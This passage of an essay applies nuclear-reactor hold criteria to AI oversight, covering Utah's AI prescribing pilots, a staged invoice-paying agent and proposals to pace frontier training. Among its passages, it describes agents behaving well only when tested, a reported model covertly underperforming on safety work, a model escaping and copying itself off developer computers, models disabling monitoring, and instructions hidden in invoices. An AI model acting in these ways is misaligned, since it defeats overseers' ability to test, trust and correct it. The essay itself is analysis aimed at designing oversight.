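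The other change removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from the list. The office does not give its reasons. The change shows that the state can withdraw some of an AI system's permissions and leave the rest in place, much as operators under the ESBWR plan could make only the affected system safe.

In a letter that April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the office declined to suspend the pilot, saying that it considered the system safe and that physicians were still overseeing it.

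The board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the office. This is useful because the office's objectives include protecting the public and fostering innovation, and an agency that promotes a technology may be slow to stop it, just as General Electric had reasons to explain away faults in its own equipment. The licensing division signs each agreement, which reduces this problem, but the division and the office are part of the same department.

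Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. An AI system could meet every state benchmark and still lack federal permission it needs. Similarly, a reactor that passes its startup tests is still bound by its license.

### An agent that pays invoices

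Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It gives the agent permissions in three stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do without approval | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Read invoices and prepare payments | Every payment, before it goes out |
| Delayed payment | Schedule payments of up to $500 to known suppliers, with a 24-hour delay | Every payment, during the delay |
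| Direct payment | Pay known suppliers up to $5,000 immediately | A random 10% of payments each week |

The Level 1 criterion is that the agent takes no irreversible action outside its current permissions. Before the first stage begins, the company lists the actions that count as irreversible, such as sending money that the bank cannot recall or deleting the only copy of a record. An attempt counts as a failure even if the bank blocks it, because the bank's controls might not work the next time.

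After a Level 1 failure, the agent goes back to the Draft stage, even if it had reached Direct payment. In the Draft stage, a person must approve each payment before any money moves, so the company can keep using the agent while staff look for the cause. The cause might be a misread instruction, wrongly set permissions, or instructions that a criminal hid in an invoice. Delayed payment would be a weaker hold condition because staff would have to notice a bad payment and cancel it in time.

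The Level 2 criterion covers mistakes that staff can correct, such as charging an invoice to the wrong department. Suppose the agent made such mistakes in 2% of cases in the Draft stage. For the next 500 payments, the company would expect 500 × 0.02 = 10 mistakes. Chance alone would make the number vary, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1.

A band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction runs from 4 to 16 mistakes. Even if the prediction is right, the result will fall outside this band about 4% of the time. A Level 2 failure should therefore lead to an investigation, not a hold, for the same reason as at a reactor with many criteria.

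The band has a lower limit because a very low count can also be a warning. If reviewers find only one mistake in 500 payments, the agent may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully, or the agent may be passing all the difficult invoices to people. Susquehanna's criterion for first criticality had limits on both sides for a similar reason.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
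| Criterion | No irreversible action, or attempt at one, outside current permissions | 4 to 16 correctable mistakes in 500 payments |
| Response | Software immediately returns the agent to the Draft stage | The agent keeps its permissions but gains no new ones while staff investigate |
| Retest | Staff rerun the failed case and variations of it without real money, then the agent repeats each stage from the beginning | A second person rechecks a sample without seeing the first review, and the next 500 payments must fall within the band |
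| Who decides | The head of risk, who does not manage the agent's team | The team's manager the first time, and the head of risk if the failure recurs |

This Level 2 response is stricter than Susquehanna's, but the invoice agent has only one Level 2 criterion, so pausing its advance after a failure has little downside.

Utah's reporting rules suggest a better way to set the band for work that needs judgment. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to report publicly how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. If two dermatologists choose different acne treatments in 4% of cases, Nolla's 96% agreement rate would be about what to expect, but the same rate would be worrying if dermatologists almost always agreed. Companies should also publish the date of each move to a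 new stage and the benchmark results that justified it, which makes it harder to lower a benchmark quietly.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

A Level 1 failure should be rare, so the company will usually have to judge the agent from a series of trials without one. Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

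(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So if physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. After 500 patients with no dangerous prescriptions, it could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. These stages can catch an AI system that often makes serious mistakes, but they cannot show that such mistakes are very rare.

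With one failure, the company would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 0.1%. It should not drop the failure from the count just because someone has explained it. If a repair changes the agent enough to justify a new count, the company should discard the earlier successes too.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. If the 500 invoices come from only 20 suppliers and the agent treats all of one supplier's invoices alike, the company has something closer to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 14% rather than 0.6%. The trials may also differ from later use. Early invoices may be simpler, and criminals have more reason to attack an agent once it can send money without approval. Utah's rule for groups of medications partly addresses this problem, since 250 clean renewals of blood pressure drugs are weak evidence about antidepressant renewals.

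Sampling creates a further difficulty. Suppose Doctronic's AI renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and made 2 dangerous mistakes among them. If physicians checked a random 5%, the chance that their sample would include at least one of the mistakes is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

With a 10% sample, the chance is 19%. On average, it would take about ten months to catch a mistake with the smaller sample and about five with the larger one, assuming the physicians recognized the mistake when they saw it.

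This calculation supports a criticism from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, which warned that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. Sampling is adequate for a Level 2 error rate, because reviewing 100 cases gives a rough estimate of how often a common error occurs. Level 1 requires checking every case. The invoice company could use software to compare each payment with the agent's permissions. A clinical pilot could automatically block any drug outside the approved list, but software would have more trouble detecting symptoms that the AI had missed.

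### Agents that behave differently when someone is checking

Unlike a pump in a nuclear startup test, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, even thousands of trials without a failure may reveal little about its behavior in ordinary use.

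One answer is to test the agent on real work. Nolla's physicians review prescriptions for real patients, so the AI has no artificial cases to recognize. The invoice company could likewise review real payments, choosing which ones only after the agent has made them. It should also avoid giving the agent different instructions for reviewed and unreviewed work.

This reduces the problem but does not remove it. An agent in the Draft stage may be able to infer that a person will approve each payment. An agent that would misuse direct access to money also has no chance to do so until it has that access. Even a long record in the Draft stage therefore cannot rule out misuse at the next stage. Reactors have the same problem to a lesser degree, so crews repeat some tests at several power levels.

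The company should therefore count trials separately at each stage and rely on some limits that the agent cannot change. For example, the bank could refuse any payment above $5,000. Then even an agent that had deliberately behaved well in every earlier trial could misuse only the amounts that the bank allowed. The lower end of the Level 2 band may also help detect an agent that is hiding its normal behavior, because it may make unusually few mistakes while people are watching.

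### A new model behind the same agent

Companies often replace the model inside an agent while keeping the agent's name and permissions. The new model may be better on average but fail in ways the old one did not. The old model's clean record should therefore not count for the new one, just as Susquehanna's utility planned to retest its injection pump from scratch after the repairs.

Doctronic proposed to use clinical outcomes in training the AI and to update its clinical guidelines regularly. The agreement does not require Doctronic to repeat the physician approval phase after an update, so physicians could approve one version's decisions and then check only a sample of a later version's decisions.

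Repeating every test after each update could be too slow. If the invoice agent handles 100 payments a day, 3,000 clean trials take 30 days, so an agent updated every two weeks would never finish them. The simplest remedy is to keep one version for a whole stage and require the model's supplier to give notice before changing it.

When an update cannot wait, staff could run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 saved invoices. If the versions choose different actions in 40 cases, staff need to review only those 40 to see what has changed. This is much quicker than a new live trial, but it will miss some problems, including mistakes that both versions make. If the new version emails a supplier with a question, for example, the saved records contain no reply, so staff cannot see what it would do next. The agent should therefore spend some time in the Delayed payment stage before it pays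 suppliers directly again.

AI agents are easier to test than reactors in one respect, because copies of the same model version are identical, while two reactors of the same design can have different construction faults. If one office tests the invoice agent thoroughly, a second office with similar invoices can reuse much of the evidence. The second office would still have to check its own permissions and bank connection.

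### Mistakes that a hold cannot reverse

Returning the agent to the Draft stage prevents further unauthorized payments, but it does not recover money already sent. The loss also depends on how quickly the hold takes effect. In two and a half hours, about as long as OpenAI's escaped model kept running after the alert, an agent making 10 payments a minute could send 1,500. If the bank accepted only 20 payments an hour, it could send no more than 50.

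Even an agent with a good record can cause a substantial loss. If its rate of unauthorized payments is 0.1%, the upper bound after 3,000 clean trials, about 10 of every 10,000 payments would be unauthorized. At $5,000 each, those 10 would cost $50,000. A large company might accept this risk in return for cheaper bookkeeping. The same failure rate would be far too high if each mistake could kill someone. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million clean trials, so testing alone cannot justify letting an agent take actions that could kill someone.

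Utah handles this problem mainly by keeping some decisions out of the pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test an AI system where a wrong answer would cause serious harm or be hard to undo. So far it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot, and the program has not included emergency care or patients in unstable condition. The office does not rule out any use permanently, but it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

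Compensation is another partial remedy. TechTarget reports that Mello found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The later Nolla agreement is clearer because it bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Liability gives Nolla a reason to prevent mistakes, and compensation may pay for an injured patient's treatment, but it cannot guarantee recovery.

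For the invoice agent, adding a supplier or changing a supplier's bank details should always need a person's approval. One wrong change could send every later payment to a thief, and each of those payments would appear to be within the agent's permissions.

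## Applying two levels to steps in AI training scale

A developer can withdraw an agent's permissions in seconds, but it cannot undo the training of a stronger model. If the model fails a test, the developer therefore has to decide whether to stop training it, stop using it, or both.

### Stopping a run, withholding a model and going back

Developers usually train a large model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The second is reinforcement learning.

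A developer saves copies of the model during training, so it can stop a run in either stage and resume from the last copy without losing much work. Stopping matters most during reinforcement learning, when the model may have tools that let it act on other computers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful model could copy itself off the developer's computers before training is complete. A good place for a hold point is between the two stages, because the developer can measure the model before teaching it to act.

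A developer can withhold a finished model from the public, from its own staff, or only from research on the model's successor. The last restriction targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next.

Going back means returning users to the earlier model. Of the three options, this is most like lowering a reactor's power, because the earlier model already has a record in use.

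| Action | What stops | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Further learning, and any actions the model takes during training | The partly trained model still exists and someone could steal it |
| Withhold the finished model | Some or all use of the model | Researchers can start training a stronger one |
| Return to the earlier model | Use of the new model where the developer controls access | Copies that outsiders have downloaded, and harm already done |

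After a Level 1 failure, a reasonable hold condition would keep the earlier model in service with its existing safeguards, stop any unfinished training run, and allow only evaluators to run the new model, on isolated computers.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of a step

Lawmakers often define large training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take, because a developer can estimate that number before starting. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of runs above 10²⁶ operations.

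That number is out of date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Two equal increases in computing power can therefore produce very different increases in ability.

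Effective compute corrects for part of this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the training method. If a developer doubles its computing power and triples its efficiency, effective compute grows sixfold. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The sixfold increase in this example would pass two of OpenAI's evaluation points, although computing power only doubled.

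Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That threshold would cover more models but would not make the steps between them more equal.

### How well developers can forecast a new model

A Level 2 criterion needs a prediction made before the step. The easiest thing to predict is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token, the loss over *N* tokens is

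loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

A loss of 0.70 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about e^(−0.70), or 50%. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

Developers can predict a large model's loss well from smaller training runs. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. But such a forecast depends on the training method staying the same.

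Forecasts that extend a trend over time have done worse. Cotra and Denain analyzed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the old trend predicts a drop of about 0.017, while the new trend predicts about 0.117. OpenAI may have predicted each model's loss accurately from smaller runs, but outsiders relying on the old trend would have been far off. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, partly because OpenAI used little test data.

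Predicting what a model can do is harder than predicting its loss. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without changing the pretraining loss. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal index, which combines many capability tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) report these scores, which come from Kaplan's article.

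| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, even though o3 is the more capable model. The tests used different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but a gap of 12 to 15 points is larger than the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet.

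Forecasts of what AI agents can do have also been too low. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. According to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, the horizon took an average of 212 days to double between 2019 and 2025. It then rose from about 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks. At the old rate it would have reached only

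5 × 2^(70/212) ≈ 6.3 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, revised a forecast that was only a month old.

One cause of such errors is that some training methods work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that tested the method only in the small run would underestimate the large run's effective compute by a factor of about 3.6.

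Developers can estimate the likely size of their forecast errors by backtesting, which means applying a forecasting method to models whose results they already know. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods this way. Some predicted agents' scores directly from computing power or release date, and others first predicted a general measure of ability. For a Level 2 criterion, a developer would choose one method, record its past errors and write down the forecast before training starts.

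### A model that beats its forecast

Suppose a developer tests its models on 400 hacking tasks. It has trained three small models with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the computing power it plans for a large one, and they solve 3.6%, 10% and 25% of the tasks. Their odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1/27, 1/9 and 1/3. The odds triple with each tenfold increase in computing power, so the large model should have odds of 1, or a success rate of 50%.

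In backtests, this method's errors had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The limited number of tasks adds another 2.5 points of random variation. Together they give

√(5² + 2.5²) ≈ 5.6 points,

and a band of two standard deviations runs from about 39% to 61%. The finished model solves 72%.

This result is good for customers, but for the people responsible for safety it is like a reactor going critical with far fewer control rods withdrawn than predicted. The odds of success are 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, which were forecast only for a run about seven times as large. If the developer evaluates its models at every doubling of effective compute, this model has in effect skipped two evaluation points. The developer may have tested its monitoring and network security only against weaker models, and its forecasts of other abilities may also be wrong.

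The result fails Level 2, so staff investigate. They write new tasks to check whether the answers had leaked into the training data, and look for cheating in the model's solutions. They also test a new training method at several sizes to see whether its benefit grows with scale. Other evaluations can continue, but the developer should not start a larger run until it has a forecast that explains the result. Large runs are infrequent enough that this requirement causes little delay. A result below 39% would also need an investigation, since a model may deliberately underperform.

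The Level 1 limit should be based on the safeguards, not the forecast. Suppose the developer has shown that its safeguards hold against models that solve up to 80% of the tasks. A model that solves 72% passes. If evaluators then give it better tools and it solves 83%, it fails Level 1, and the developer withholds it until stronger safeguards have passed testing. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar arrangement, with a significant buffer between the ability that staff must report and the ability that triggers a pause.

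An attempt by the model to disable its monitoring should fail Level 1 whatever the score. A score near 100% should also fail, because the tests would then be too easy to show how much more the model could do. A second large miss in the same direction, after staff have corrected the forecast, should fail too, because it would mean that they still cannot predict what the next run will produce.

A recent case suggests how hard the investigation could be. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI help with research had probably caused much of the increase, but it lacked decisive evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's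 models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. On this view, Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because AI help could keep increasing, while a change of method might bring only one jump.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

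### How much time horizons grow during a hold

A hold sets a developer back further when other developers are moving faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a hold of *d* days. The last column starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon the paper reports for a public model.

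| Length of hold | Growth in time horizon | From 27 hours to about |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 9% | 30 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 76% | 48 hours |

These figures estimate how far a rival would advance if it kept to the trend while the holding developer made no progress. They are less informative about how much harder the rival's new tasks would be. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

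Everyday research may also be harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. The practical progress lost in a 90-day hold could therefore be well below 76%.

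### Amodei's proposed wait

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He based it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could block training it considered too risky.

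The wait would apply even if the model had passed every test, and it would end after a set time, whereas a Level 1 hold lasts until the developer has resolved a failure. Evaluators could run their tests during the wait, and a Level 1 failure would extend it. The government could then use its blocking power to keep a developer from ending the hold too early.

Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

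Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Fourteen days is also short for investigating a surprise. Vermont Yankee's two stops during its power increase took 41 days, even though its engineers were studying a single component.

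### A limit that lifts on evidence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a hold with no fixed length. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This is closer to a Level 1 hold because it would end when evidence showed that the milestone had been met.

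Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones. Across this narrow range, the typical probability of the correct token rises only from about 50% to 51%. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to cross it at the company's old rate of progress, but would take about seven weeks at the new rate. A developer would therefore have little time to agree on a limit after the first warning.

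A common limit would also require developers to measure loss the same way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 700 averages 0.70 per token over 1,000 tokens but 0.54 over 1,300. Developers could avoid this by using the same test text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

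Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Kaplan worries most that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are better candidates for Level 1 criteria than loss, which fits Level 2 better.

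### The charge of regulatory capture

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for AI regulation has drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A large developer can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a small one, so it may gain from rules that require them.

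This objection is weaker against the wait, which would mostly constrain whichever company is ahead. Anthropic also expects its recommended threshold of 10²⁵ operations to affect it more than it affects most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient. That is some evidence that the recommendation is not self-interested, although outsiders cannot check the comparison.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the same essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A government that could block training would partly address this concern, but it would still depend on the companies for much of its technical knowledge, as nuclear plants depended on General Electric. People outside the companies should be able to change the criteria, no matter who proposes them.

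### Losing ground to a developer that does not stop

A developer that holds alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that keeps going. If the rival is less careful, the hold could make the most advanced AI more dangerous. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

One reply is that good practices spread. Amodei reports that rival companies become much more interested in a safety practice when Anthropic's new hires tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. This seems plausible for practices that are inexpensive to copy, but it is weaker support for a 90-day hold, which costs far more. The evidence also comes from Anthropic, which benefits from this account.

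Another reply is that a developer can later recover much of the progress it loses during a hold on large runs. Its researchers can keep improving their training methods during the hold and apply all the improvements afterward. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. It also makes the next step larger, and rivals could steal the new methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit, because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. A developer could reduce the danger by making its first runs after a hold smaller, much as Vermont Yankee's 2005 plan halved later power steps after a Level 1 stop.

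Regulators could also limit the computing power that companies spend on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labor stayed the same and research compute fell by half, progress would slow to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former rate. A limit on research compute would therefore slow the growth of the overhang without stopping it. Safety research could be exempt, but companies would have an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit.

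The most direct reply is to bind every leading developer to the same minimum. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker triggers, or ones that nobody can verify, the others come under pressure to match it. Common triggers reduce that pressure if outsiders can check compliance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Independent evaluators could use the data on computing power to check whether a developer had stopped a run.

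A US law would not bind developers in China, so Amodei also wants an agreement with China on AI safety, while keeping US export controls. Until there is one, a long hold by US developers alone depends on their being far enough ahead. Better training methods make their lead harder to judge, because if a developer can build a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the number of chips a rival has is weaker evidence of how close it is.
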